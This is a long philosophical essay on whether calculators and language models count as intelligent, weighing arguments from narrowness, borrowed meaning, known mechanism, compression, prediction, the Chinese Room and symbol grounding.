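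Hauser also imagines a laptop, Sparky, that adds by exactly the same steps as the calculator Cal but can run other programs too. It would be odd to say that Sparky calculates and Cal doesn't, when both do the same thing with the same numbers. He quotes the philosopher Fred Dretske, who said in a 1985 address, "Machines and the Mental", that we don't deny someone the capacity to love because they can't do differential calculus. Anyone who claims that one ability requires others should say which others, how many, and why.

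Rapaport answers by distinguishing two senses of "thinking". In the minimal sense, a thing thinks if it has at least one mental ability, so Cal, unsurprisingly, thinks. Cal doesn't think in the maximal sense, which requires all or most mental abilities, roughly enough to pass for a person in conversation. Rapaport adds that the abilities have to be connected. Sparky's word processor isn't connected to its adding program (and word processing may not be a mental ability at all), so having both doesn't bring Sparky closer to having a mind.

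Rapaport's distinction seems to me to settle most of this dispute.

A calculator's narrowness is a sound argument that it lacks general intelligence, which is close to true by definition, but a poor argument that adding involves no intelligence at all.

Arithmetic is not inherently narrow either. The arithmetic inside a language model is mostly multiplication and addition, which a person could in principle do with a calculator and a printout of the weights. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly two operations per weight for each token, so at five seconds an operation, the first token would take more than 30,000 years. The calculator would still do only sums, so the breadth would belong to the whole arrangement of person, calculator and printout, not to the calculator itself.

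### Borrowed meaning

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) gives the best-known version of this argument. The philosopher John Searle says that he understands stories in English well, in French less well, in German still less, and in Chinese not at all. He says his car and his adding machine understand nothing, because "they are not in that line of business". He grants that people say an adding machine "knows how" to add but not to divide, or that an automatic door "knows" when to open. He thinks these metaphors come naturally because tools are extensions of our purposes, and we lend them our own intentionality, the philosophers' word for the way a thought or a sentence is about something.

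Searle was mainly arguing about more impressive machines, such as the programs Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. If a story said that a man's hamburger arrived burnt and he stormed out of the restaurant without paying, such a program could answer that he didn't eat it, though the story didn't say so. Searle held that the program understood no more than an adding machine does. He defended this with the Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he can't read.

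Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, denies that computers even do arithmetic. He argues that people do the arithmetic, using the computer as an instrument. The machine only manipulates electrical impulses to which people have assigned numerical meanings. Symbols carry information, in his sense, only if they have some relevance for the thing that manipulates them.

A simple circuit illustrates the point about assigned meanings. Some components put out a high voltage only when both their inputs are high. Such a component computes "and" if engineers let high voltage stand for "true", but "or" if they let low voltage stand for "true", and nothing in its physical makeup favours either reading.

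That seems to count against the calculator, but the argument still needs an account of what would make a symbol mean something *to* a device. Hauser objects that Searle's version risks becoming a demand for consciousness, which no outside observer can check. He prefers Dretske's 1985 account, which includes something observable, the causal links between signs and things. A person's word "dog" is connected with the sight and sound of dogs. A computer may store the rule that every dog is an animal, but no dog ever prompts it to use the word.

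Hauser replies that people blind from birth can use colour words meaningfully, and that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, wrote books whose words surely meant something to her, though Rapaport points out that she had causal links through touch. Hauser also argues that numbers are a bad case for this kind of theory, because nobody can see or hear a number. Perhaps meaning two by "2" requires only the ability to count things. A person cut off from all outside sensation could still count breaths, and Hauser thinks Cal could meet that requirement by counting key presses.

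Rapaport objects that an ordinary calculator can't count its key presses. He finds a better link inside the device, between the numeral on a button, the internal state the button produces and the operation the device performs on that state. This link is enough for meaning in a minimal sense. But the calculator can't set itself a problem, interpret its own answer or connect addition with counting, so it lacks anything like a theory of arithmetic. This seems the right account of what the calculator lacks, and it has the advantage that one could test other machines for the same abilities.

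Ludwig Wittgenstein asked whether a calculating machine calculates, and he looked for the answer outside the machine. *Wittgenstein, Turing, and the Intelligence of Games* (Lupacchini, 2026) quotes his example of a machine that came into existence by accident. Someone happens to press its keys, or an animal walks over them, and it gives the product of 25 and 20. Wittgenstein commented that the signs of mathematics must also be used "in mufti", that is, in civilian clothes. People count apples and measure planks with numbers, and this use outside mathematics gives the signs their meaning.

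On this view the accidental machine produces only marks, while an identical machine on a shop counter produces prices. Searle located meaning in the causal powers of the brain, so he held that no program could supply it. If meaning lies in use, how far a machine shares in it depends on what the machine and the people around it do with the signs. The shop calculator may still have no share, because the shopkeeper may be the only one using them. Wittgenstein thought that "a machine thinks" sounded somehow nonsensical, like a question about the colour of the number 3.

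### Known mechanism

An engineer can explain every step of a calculator's work. In a simple electronic adder, each number is a row of ones and zeros, and the circuit works through the columns from the right. In each column, it combines one digit from each number with the carry from the previous column. It writes 1 if an odd number of these three digits are 1, and it carries 1 if at least two are. To add 6 (0110) and 7 (0111), it writes 1, then 0 with a carry, then 1 with a carry, then 1, which gives 1101, or 13. After an explanation like this, many people feel that there is nothing left to call intelligence.

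Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz made a similar point in the *Monadology* of 1714. He imagined a machine that could perceive, enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as if into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing other parts, but nothing that would explain a perception.

But a visitor to an enlarged brain would find much the same thing. Neurons receive chemical signals and pass on electrical ones, and no single neuron understands arithmetic. If neuroscientists one day explain the whole process, the premise that a known mechanism cannot be intelligent will imply that people are not intelligent. It will also imply that they stopped being intelligent when the explanation was complete, although nothing in their heads had changed. Leibniz could escape this because he thought that perception belonged to a simple, immaterial substance. But his objection then applied to every mechanism, known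 or unknown, so knowing the calculator's circuit diagram does not strengthen it.

In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Minsky makes a related objection to the idea that nobody could ever explain creativity just because nobody can explain it now. He doubts that geniuses differ basically from other people, except in having an unusual combination of abilities, none of them very special alone. If he is right, a good explanation of Beethoven would also contain only unremarkable parts.

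Still, learning how a system works can be a good reason to think less of it, depending on the mechanism revealed. Someone who watches a mind-reader name card after card, and then spots the accomplice with a mirror, should change their opinion. It would be similarly disappointing to find that a machine that seemed to reason was using a lookup table, a stored list that pairs every possible input with a ready-made output. The calculator's adder instead uses a compact general method that works for sums nobody has ever entered, and, as Hauser notes, a person who worked through the same method by hand would be calculating. On this better version of the argument, the calculator does rather well within its one subject.

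The same correction applies to systems that nobody can yet explain. If fully explaining a system doesn't make it less intelligent, then our inability to explain a large network isn't evidence that it thinks.

### Lack of purposes

The word "tool" describes a relation between a thing and its user. A bookkeeper adds up figures for an employer and a sheepdog moves sheep for a farmer, yet both are intelligent to some degree, so being used by somebody doesn't rule out intelligence. The argument works only if the calculator has no goals of its own, which is surely true, and if intelligence requires such goals.

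People often object that computers can only do what we tell them. Hauser asks how a critic could know that people are any freer. If the evidence is an inner sense of freedom, each person has it only in their own case, and without that sense it is unclear how anyone could show that even they themselves are free. Rapaport adds that human beings, too, can do only what their make-up allows. If the objection is that machines are predictable, even a calculator can surprise its owner. On many models, pressing a number, the multiplication key and then the equals key repeatedly gives the number's successive powers, which the manual often doesn't mention.

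These replies answer the objection about freedom better than the one about purpose. A critic can set free will aside and still object that nothing matters to a calculator, because a wrong answer does it no harm and it never looks for a sum to do. This is close to Dretske's demand that symbols have some relevance for the thing that handles them.

But having purposes and being intelligent do not seem to require each other. A bacterium that swims towards sugar has something like a purpose of its own but very little intelligence. A machine that answered every scientific question correctly but never asked one would have no purposes of its own, yet few people would call it stupid. A calculator's lack of purposes is a good reason to deny that it is an agent, and it matters a great deal to questions about responsibility. It is a much weaker reason to deny that a calculator is intelligent, unless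 one accepts Dretske's view that meaning itself depends on having something at stake.

### What breadth can answer

Suppose an engineer keeps adding functions to a calculator until it converts currencies, plays chess, checks spelling and does ten thousand other jobs. The calculator is no longer narrow if we count jobs, although Rapaport would still ask whether the functions are related.

Adding functions doesn't answer the other arguments. If the digits on the original display meant something only to the user, so do the bus times. The engineer can explain each new function as completely as the old ones. A device with ten thousand functions has no more purposes of its own than a device with one, just as a larger toolbox has no more than a smaller one. Searle said that his argument didn't depend on the details of Schank's programs and would apply to any computer simulation of human mental phenomena,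 so pointing out that a language model does thousands of different things, unlike an adding machine, doesn't answer him.

No engineer added a language model's abilities one by one, and this may matter to the argument from borrowed meaning. If understanding a number partly consists in connecting it with counting, prices and crates of bottles, then a system that makes such connections has something that a calculator with many added functions lacks. But the difference would lie in the connections, and a long list of tasks is at best indirect evidence that they exist. Searle would not accept even the connections as understanding, since he would regard them as more symbols.

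### A difference of degree

The opposite view is that the calculator has a little intelligence. The first study panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a long-running Stanford University project, took this position in its September 2016 report. AI100's *Defining AI* adopts the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's definition of intelligence as the quality that enables an entity "to function appropriately and with foresight in its environment". The panel treated intelligence as a spectrum with several dimensions, on which a calculator and a human brain differ in scale, speed, degree of autonomy and generality, but not in kind. It would place thermostats, cruise control, speech recognition software, Go programs and animal brains on the same spectrum.

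The panel's view turns two of the arguments into measurements. A calculator scores low on generality because it is narrow, and low on autonomy because it has no purposes. Anyone who believes in a sharp boundary must say where it falls between a thermostat, a worm, a mouse and a person, and the panel's view avoids that problem.

But Nilsson's definition, which is the panel's own standard, requires foresight, and a calculator has none, so it may not belong on the spectrum at all. The panel also didn't answer the argument from borrowed meaning. Searle anticipated the appeal to degrees. He accepted that understanding comes in degrees, as his French and German show, but insisted that the adding machine has none. Machines and brains could differ by degree on the panel's four dimensions and still differ in kind on a fifth.

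A difference of degree can still be important. A hill differs from a mountain only in size, but that difference matters to climbers. AI100 concedes a similar point when it says that simple devices like calculators bear little resemblance to today's AI.

### How calculation lost its standing

If arithmetic lies on the same scale as other thought, it is odd that almost nobody calls a calculator intelligent. This is partly because calculation is no longer seen as a hallmark of human intelligence. Hauser finds it ironic that philosophers once denied minds to animals because they couldn't do things like mathematics, and now deny minds to computers because they lack the feeling and perception that animals have.

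The historian Lorraine Daston has studied this loss of standing in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* (2018). Its first section, "The Strange Death of Calculation", opens in a schoolroom that might be in Babylonia, Song Dynasty China or fourteenth-century France.

During the French Revolution, the engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce an enormous set of logarithmic and trigonometric tables. He took his method from Adam Smith's account of a pin factory, in which each worker performs one small step. According to Charles Babbage, who described the project in 1832, a few leading mathematicians chose the formulas. A second group of seven or eight people turned the formulas into numbers and laid out the work. Between 60 and 80 others filled in the tables, using only addition and subtraction.

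They could do this because of the method of differences. In the table of squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, the gaps between neighbours are 3, 5, 7 and 9, and each gap is 2 larger than the one before. A worker who knows this can find the next square by addition alone, since 9 + 2 is 11 and 25 + 11 is 36. For logarithms, no row of gaps is exactly constant, but if you take the gaps between the gaps, and repeat, you reach a row that is close enough to constant over a short stretch of the table. The second group worked out the starting values and gaps for each stretch, and the workers added their way down the page.

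Babbage reported that nine-tenths of these workers knew no arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction, and that they usually made fewer mistakes than colleagues who knew more. He designed his Difference Engine to do their part of the job with gears.

Calculation lost some of its prestige when people with little schooling began to do it in quantity, before any machine did it well, so the low opinion of the calculator can't be only a defensive reaction to machines. De Prony's workers were no doubt as intelligent as anyone else, but the planners had given them a job that needed very little of their intelligence. Machines later shifted the effort again without eliminating it. Daston observes that they placed new demands on human intelligence.

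The workers also count against a strict version of the argument from borrowed meaning. Most of them probably had no idea what a logarithm was, and the surveyors and astronomers who would use the tables were elsewhere, yet nobody doubts that the workers calculated. They did know what a number was, so their case doesn't refute the argument as it applies to a calculator. But it suggests that a person can do a lot of competent work with symbols whose point only other people understand.

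### The AI effect

Since computers arrived, people have treated one task after another as a sign of intelligence until a machine could do it, and then called it routine computation. The historian Pamela McCorduck described this pattern, now usually called the AI effect, as an "odd paradox" of AI research. A saying known as Tesler's theorem defines AI as whatever hasn't been done yet. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, critics replied that it had won by brute force.

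Researchers often complain about the effect because it seems to guarantee that they can never succeed. But the name covers two different changes. One is a change of label. Software that reads printed text was once a central problem of AI. After it became a standard product, people stopped calling it AI, much as they stopped calling cars horseless carriages. AI100 mostly describes this change when it says that people get used to a technology and newer technology takes over the name. The change of label doesn't show whether the earlier program was intelligent.

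The other is a change of judgement, and the accusation of bias then has to be examined case by case. Chess is the clearest example of a fair correction. If, as Chollet argues, skill at chess points to general ability in a person but not in a machine built for the game, then dropping chess as a test of general intelligence was the right response to Deep Blue. People had dropped arithmetic as a test long before.

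The case is different if all that has changed is that people now know how the program works. The roboticist Rodney Brooks noted in 2002 that people tend to call a system "just computation" once they understand it. Unless the explanation reveals a trick, this objection repeats the argument from known mechanism and fails for the same reason. Some researchers suspect that people raise it because they want to keep a special place for human beings, which may be true but wouldn't make the objection false.

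Critics can show good faith by saying in advance what result would change their minds and why it would be better evidence than the last one. People who praised chess as a test of intelligence in 1960 and dismissed it in 1997 could reasonably say they had learned something, but that defense becomes less convincing if critics repeat it after every success. Yet if machines keep passing single tests without having the general ability the tests were meant to detect, the most likely lesson is that no single task is a good test.

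### Where European law draws the line

Laws on AI need some way to exclude ordinary software, even while philosophers disagree about what intelligence is. The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system partly by its capacity to infer, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. In February 2025 the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on this definition. They exclude basic data processing that follows fixed, explicit instructions, such as sorting a database or using a spreadsheet without AI features, and a pocket calculator would plainly be excluded too. They also exclude a classical chess program, which searches through moves and scores positions by a preset formula. The definition doesn't depend on breadth, so a spam filter that has learned from examples can count as AI even though it does one job, while a spreadsheet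 with hundreds of functions doesn't. The boundary is not entirely clear, because the guidelines include some systems that reason from knowledge written down by human experts, and it can be hard to say when following written rules amounts to reasoning. But the definition exists to decide who has legal duties, and a system can meet it without anyone claiming that the system understands anything.

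## The view that intelligence is information processing

The European guidelines sort software by how it gets from inputs to outputs, and they take no position on whether that process amounts to intelligence. Many computer scientists and psychologists hold the information-processing view, that intelligence consists in manipulating information in the right way, whatever material does it. Neurons, silicon chips and a clerk with a pencil would be equally intelligent if they carried out the right process. People who hold the view disagree about which process that is.

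### Symbols and search

The classic version of this view comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs in the 1950s. In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), they proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means" for acting with general intelligence.

A symbol in their sense is a physical pattern, such as a row of voltages in a memory chip. Symbols combine into expressions, which the system can create, change, copy and destroy. An expression designates an object if the system, given the expression, can affect the object or behave in a way that depends on it. Some expressions designate processes that the system can carry out, so it can follow instructions it has written for itself. A symbol must also be able to stand for any expression, and memory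 must have practically no limit. General-purpose computers come close to meeting this definition, but a basic pocket calculator doesn't because it can't write itself a new procedure.

"Necessary" means that any system with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system could be organised to show general intelligence. This doesn't imply that every computer is intelligent. An office computer that runs the payroll could show general intelligence only if it were organised differently.

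Newell and Simon offered this as an empirical claim that could be false, and compared it to the germ theory of disease. Their evidence for sufficiency was the growing list of programs that could play games, prove theorems or schedule work. Their evidence for necessity came from psychology, where programs modelled on people thinking aloud reproduced some of the steps people took. They also argued that no rival theory was nearly as specific. That argument is weaker now that neural networks are a serious rival. Agüera y Arcas (2025), in *Life, Intelligence, Consciousness*, calls it increasingly untenable to insist on explicit symbols when networks without them can reason. A defender could answer that a network runs on a digital computer, whose ones and zeros are symbols too. But as *Physical symbol system* explains, drawing on David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau, the hypothesis would then mean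 only that intelligence can take digital form.

The lecture also describes the organisation that a symbol system needs. Having a problem means having a test for solutions and a way to generate candidates. A program that tried whole numbers one after another would never solve 7x + 3 = 2x + 20. A better program compares the equation with the form it wants, "x = some number", and removes the differences. It subtracts 2x from both sides (5x + 3 = 20), then subtracts 3 (5x = 17), and divides by 5 to get 3.4. Newell and Simon say that a procedure of this kind shows considerable intelligence. They hold that intelligence, for a system with limited resources, consists in choosing wisely what to do next.

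More search doesn't mean more intelligence. When Newell and Simon were writing, chess programs sometimes examined a million branches, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred because they recognised which moves deserved attention. Newell and Simon estimated that master-level play might take some 50,000 stored patterns. They also thought brute-force search was an unpromising route to good chess, but Deep Blue's later success suggested otherwise.

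### Compression

Other researchers identify intelligence with compression, the ability to describe data briefly. This view applies to language models because predicting text well and compressing it are the same task.

Suppose a sender and a receiver have identical copies of a program that predicts the next word. Both already have "the cat sat", and the sender wants to transmit "on the mat". The program gives "on" a probability of ¼, then "the" ½, then "mat" ⅛. The sender draws a line from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible next words in proportion to their probabilities, so "on" gets a quarter of the line. The sender then divides that quarter in the same way for the following word, and so on. After three words the remaining segment has length ¼ × ½ × ⅛ = 1/64, and about six binary digits are enough to identify it. The receiver uses the program to divide the line in the same way and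 follows the digits to recover the words.

Without predictions, each word from a vocabulary of 1,024 would take ten binary digits, and the message would take thirty. In general, a word with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. As *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) sets out, the probability of a whole text is the product of these word-by-word probabilities, so the bit counts add up. Their average is the cross-entropy loss from pretraining, measured in bits (the 0.69 for a probability of one half is one bit). Conversely, a code that uses three bits for a word in effect gives it a probability of ⅛.

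To compress data, a program has to find regularities in it. A file that lists every product of two numbers up to 9,999 has nearly a hundred million lines, but a few lines of code can regenerate it, and anyone who discovered that code from the file alone would have discovered multiplication. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2023) found that regularities learned in one medium can help in another. Chinchilla, a language model trained mainly on text, compressed image patches to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for the standard image format PNG. It also compressed recorded speech better than a specialised format did. These figures exclude the model's 70 billion weights, which the receiver would need. With the weights included, the model would do much worse than the standard formats on any data set of moderate size. Marcus Hutter's prize for compressing a sample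 of Wikipedia avoids this problem by counting the size of the decompression program.

### Prediction

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in *What is Intelligence?* (2025) that prediction and intelligence are equivalent. In a film by the think tank Antikythera, he recalls work on Google's phone keyboard, which suggests the next word from the statistics of what people type, and says of that feature that "we all knew that it was going to suck." He was then surprised in 2021 when Google's LaMDA, a far larger next-word predictor, could hold an interesting conversation and do many language tasks. This raised the question of whether intelligence was a side effect of predicting well or whether prediction and intelligence were "actually equivalent".

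He uses "prediction" broadly. According to a review in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026), even bacteria count, because they predict sequences of events that may affect their survival. In an interview, *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2025), he explains that anything that copies itself in a changing environment, especially one with other living things, benefits from responding and predicting. He adds that he isn't sure life and intelligence differ at all. The book's introduction, published online by Antikythera, describes face recognition and chess programs as special cases of prediction in limited domains.

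Equating intelligence with prediction seems too strong. Someone who correctly predicts that drinking will give them a hangover, and drinks anyway, can still be acting badly despite predicting well. A defender could add that an intelligent system picks the action with the best predicted outcome, but "best" depends on a goal, and accurate prediction doesn't supply one. It is more plausible that prediction is a large part of intelligence and that a system also has to use its predictions.

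### The calculator again

If all information processing were intelligence, a calculator would be intelligent, because it takes in information, transforms it and displays a result. It also predicts what follows "13 × 14 =" better than most people, and its circuit compresses the hundred-million-line file very well.

One reply is that intelligent processing involves search. An adder never chooses what to do next, because its designers foresaw every case. Newell and Simon make a similar point when they observe that the role of intelligence is hard to see in narrow tasks, where a designer can foresee all the variations. But they admit that the search tree of their own algebra program never branches, and they still credit the program with intelligence because its built-in knowledge leads straight to the answer. An adder's built-in knowledge does the same. Anyone who gives this reply must therefore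 concede that the better a method becomes, the more it resembles a calculator's.

Another reply is that a trained network learned its methods, while engineers built the calculator's methods in. This difference is real, but it concerns the systems' history. If someone copies a trained network's weights to a second computer, the second machine has learned nothing, yet it processes information exactly as the first does. Anyone who holds that intelligence lies in the processing must call both machines intelligent or neither. A defender who still requires learning has to mean the ability to keep learning, which makes it hard to explain why a person with severe amnesia who can still talk and reason counts as intelligent.

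Or perhaps the processing must use a model of the world. *The Nature of Intelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defines intelligence as building and refining models of reality and using them to reconstruct the past or predict the future, to guide decisions. O'Reilly's *In search of a model for modeling intelligence* reports strong evidence that natural intelligences rely on internal models, but asks whether artificial ones must too. This reply probably comes closest to what people find missing in a calculator, which has no model of crates, bottles or prices. But a model has to be *about* something, so defenders of this reply must explain how states inside a machine can be about anything, and they again face Dretske's complaint about borrowed meaning.

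The last option is to accept that the calculator has a little intelligence. Newell and Simon wrote that intelligence is not "an all-or-none matter", and Agüera y Arcas could place the calculator with the other narrow predictors. This is consistent, but it means that information processing alone doesn't separate intelligent things from the rest. The distinction then has to depend on the range or quality of the processing, which leads back to the dispute over how to measure breadth.

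### The Chinese Room

Searle's objection applies to every version of this view, because he denies that running any program could be enough for understanding. He imagines himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in strings of Chinese characters, which are meaningless shapes to him, and he follows the rules to pass other shapes back. A Chinese speaker outside would find his answers as good as a native speaker's. As *Capish, Comprehendes, Computes?* puts it, the rulebook contains no semantic information, only instructions for manipulating symbols. Searle does everything that a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand any Chinese.

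The systems reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man in the room is only one component, like a computer's processor. The whole system, including the rulebook and the pages of notes, may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. Searle argued that the whole system would then be inside the man, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

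That answer assumes that a person must understand whatever goes on inside him, which is doubtful. If asked in English whether he understood Chinese, the man would say no, but if asked in Chinese, he would produce a fluent yes without knowing that he had. Searle takes the English answer as decisive, but a defender of the systems reply can say that it covers only one of two processes running in the same head. Intuition isn't much help either, because nobody has a reliable sense of what such a large process could amount to. By the earlier estimate, a clerk doing a large model's arithmetic by hand would need more than 30,000 years for one token. The systems reply shows that Searle's argument is incomplete, but it does not show that the system understands anything.

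Searle also remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a storm to leave us wet. Agüera y Arcas thinks such arguments assume something mysterious at the core of the mind. He prefers to identify things by what they do. In the book he imagines an artificial kidney made of carbon nanotubes, which a patient would accept as a kidney because it does a kidney's job.

The artificial kidney supports only half of his case. It shows that a kidney can be made of unusual material, but it works because it filters blood, which a computer simulation of a kidney would not do. Simulation gives us the real thing only where the product is information. A simulated calculator, for example, does give the product of 13 and 14. If intelligence consists in producing good answers and decisions, it resembles calculation in this respect. Searle thought that understanding was more like the storm, and neither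 example settles whether he was right.

### Symbol grounding and the octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a machine could mean something to the machine itself. He compared its situation to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more characters. Early AI programs were often like this. When Newell and his colleagues introduced a way of storing data as lists that pointed to other lists, other programmers kept asking where the actual data were. Newell and Simon recalled that there were none, only symbols that designated other symbols.

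Harnad's solution was to connect some symbols directly to the senses. Someone who has learned to recognise horses and stripes by sight can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", and would probably recognise one when they saw it. Most words can get their meaning from descriptions like this, provided that some get theirs directly from the senses.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and becomes expert at the statistical patterns in the messages, though it has never seen the islands. One day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It can manage small talk, and when the other islander sends plans for a coconut catapult,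 it can reply that it is a cool idea, though it couldn't build one. But when the islander reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form (the marks or sounds of language) has no way to learn meaning, which they define as a relation between form and something outside language.

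They also made a testable claim. The language model GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals", and they suggested that no model trained on form alone could. This proved wrong the same year, when GPT-3, also trained only on text, added two-digit numbers almost perfectly after seeing a few examples. A defender can fairly reply that adding correctly isn't understanding numbers, as the calculator shows. But then the bear can't serve as a test either, since a model might also give good advice about bears without understanding the advice.

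Many current models train on images and sound as well as text. Bender and Koller's argument doesn't cover these models because it concerned form alone, and linking words to pictures is a step in the direction Harnad recommended. Searle had already considered a robot with a camera and replied that the camera would only send the man in the room more symbols. But a signal from an eye is also just a pattern of impulses by the time it reaches the brain, so anyone who thinks this disqualifies the machine has to explain why it doesn't disqualify people.

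Another answer is that words get most of their meaning from each other. *Language Models Model Language* (Borchmann, 2025) takes this view from the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak. To use "justice" correctly, a model needs to master its relations to "fairness", "law", "crime" and thousands of other words. Some expressions, such as "perpetual motion machine", have meaning but no referent. This account works well for abstract words and less well for a concrete word like "stick". Mańczak himself held, as Harnad does, that the meaning of certain words must be taken as given, or all definitions would be circular. Borchmann adds that we don't demand that a calculator understand "1+2" before we accept it as useful, and he calls it irrelevant whether a model's mastery amounts to human-like understanding. This is a good defence of language models as tools and as models of language, but it sets aside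 Harnad's question.

### Does a rock compute?

Another objection is that the information-processing view is empty because everything processes information. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object carries out every computation of a certain basic kind. Searle wrote a few years later that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in the wall was bound to have the same structure as the program. If they are right, a rock also runs whatever program makes people intelligent.

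A rock can be described as doing arithmetic if someone assigns meanings to its physical states afterwards. The rock is in one state at noon and a slightly different one a second later, and someone could label the first "6 + 7" and the second "13". But nothing about the rock determines what it would have done with 6 + 8, whereas pressing a different key on a calculator would give a different answer, even if nobody ever presses it.

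In *Physical Computation* (2015), the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini adds the condition that a thing computes only if it is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate its states according to a rule. Such a mechanism can malfunction, as a calculator does when it shows 14 for 6 + 7, but a rock can't, because it has no function. Agüera y Arcas makes much the same distinction when he says that kidneys are for something and rocks aren't. Philosophers still dispute where functions come from, but the distinction is clear enough to keep the view from being trivial. It doesn't exclude the calculator, which is a clear example of a computing mechanism.

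### Bodies and other people

Melanie Mitchell objects that the view separates intelligence from the rest of the person. Companies often define AGI in terms of "cognitive" tasks, but she doubts that anyone can isolate cognitive intelligence from the physical and social kinds. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she calls it a fallacy to assume that intelligence is all in the brain. She cites evidence that abstract thought uses the brain's maps of the body, and argues that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests that a "pure rationality" could exist apart from emotions and culture.

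Agüera y Arcas thinks that brains grew in bats, birds, whales and primates mainly because these animals lived in increasingly complex groups. Another animal is harder to predict than a fruit because it is also predicting you. He concludes that social intelligence is an especially demanding kind of information processing, though he could also describe catching a ball as information processing.

They may partly be answering different questions. A person paralysed in an accident can remain as intelligent as before, so exercising intelligence doesn't seem to require much movement. But that person learned to think while moving about among other people, so the example doesn't show that anyone could learn to think without doing that. Mitchell's doubt is therefore a stronger reason to question whether a system trained on text will acquire *human* intelligence than to reject the information-processing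 view. It is also a reason to question tests that score cognitive abilities separately and treat the total as general intelligence.

### "It only predicts the next word"

People who reject the information-processing view, and some who accept it, dismiss language models by saying that they only predict the next word. This describes a model's output and what pretraining rewards, but not the computation that produces the output.

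A network can predict what follows the text "13 × 14 =" in several ways, only one of which is arithmetic. It might give 182 a high probability because it multiplies the two numbers, or because it has stored their product. It might also give some probability to every three-digit number beginning with 1, because such numbers often follow multiplication problems of this size.

Older language models also predicted the next word, but by a simpler method. They counted how often each word followed the previous few words in a collection of text. Borchmann points out that "Anna likes cats" and "Lily loves dogs" have nothing in common for such a model. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of ten words, so, as Schüle explains, designers typically limited the context to about three words. A neural network represents words as lists of numbers, gives similar lists to words that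 occur in similar contexts, and can assign sensible probabilities to sentences that nobody has written before. "It only predicts the next word" is equally true of both systems, so it can't be what makes one of them unintelligent.

Predicting the next word can also require other tasks, such as translation when the text is a bilingual page. Keller and Eisenmann compare training with evolution, which in effect rewards only survival and reproduction but has produced animals that defend territories and form friendships. They also cite research that traced a model's internal steps and found that it chose possible rhymes before it began a line of verse. The comparison with evolution shows that a simple objective can lead to complicated abilities, but not that it will, since bacteria have been under the same pressure for longer than any animal and have stayed fairly simple.

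Enthusiasts sometimes make the opposite mistake and claim that good prediction must involve understanding. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, for example, argued that a model can predict the culprit's name at the end of a detective novel only if it has followed the plot. But predicting the name correctly barely reduces the training loss. With eight equally likely suspects, solving the case reduces the loss by three bits. A novel of 100,000 tokens at three bits each has a total loss of 300,000 bits, so the reduction is one part in 100,000. The same kind of reasoning may help with many other texts, and those small reductions could add up. A network could also achieve some of them more simply, by learning that novelists rarely make the culprit the first person the police arrest.

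## From many tasks to understanding: the argument and its counterexamples

If a model correctly names the culprit in a mystery story, that one answer rarely shows whether it followed the plot. People who credit language models with intelligence usually reply that the models do thousands of different tasks, and that understanding explains this better than any collection of tricks.

### The case in *Nature*

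The best-known recent version of this argument comes from Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a *Nature* comment from February 2026. They informally define a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, with breadth across fields such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth within each. They set no exact threshold and rely on clear cases. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they treat human beings as a clear case of general intelligence and a pocket calculator as a clear case of its absence, however good it is at sums.

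Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson lists in an account for the University of California. The lowest tier, the level of the Turing test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In a San Diego study from March 2025, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they took the real people for human. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues say the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and they don't require the third because hardly any human would reach it.

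They then turn to how we judge one another. We infer that other people understand from what they say and do, not by looking inside their heads, and usually on much weaker evidence than we already have for language models. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would, if true, explain the evidence better than its rivals. General intelligence would be the best explanation of such a broad record in a human being, and the argument depends on the assumption that nothing we know about the models gives us a better explanation of theirs.

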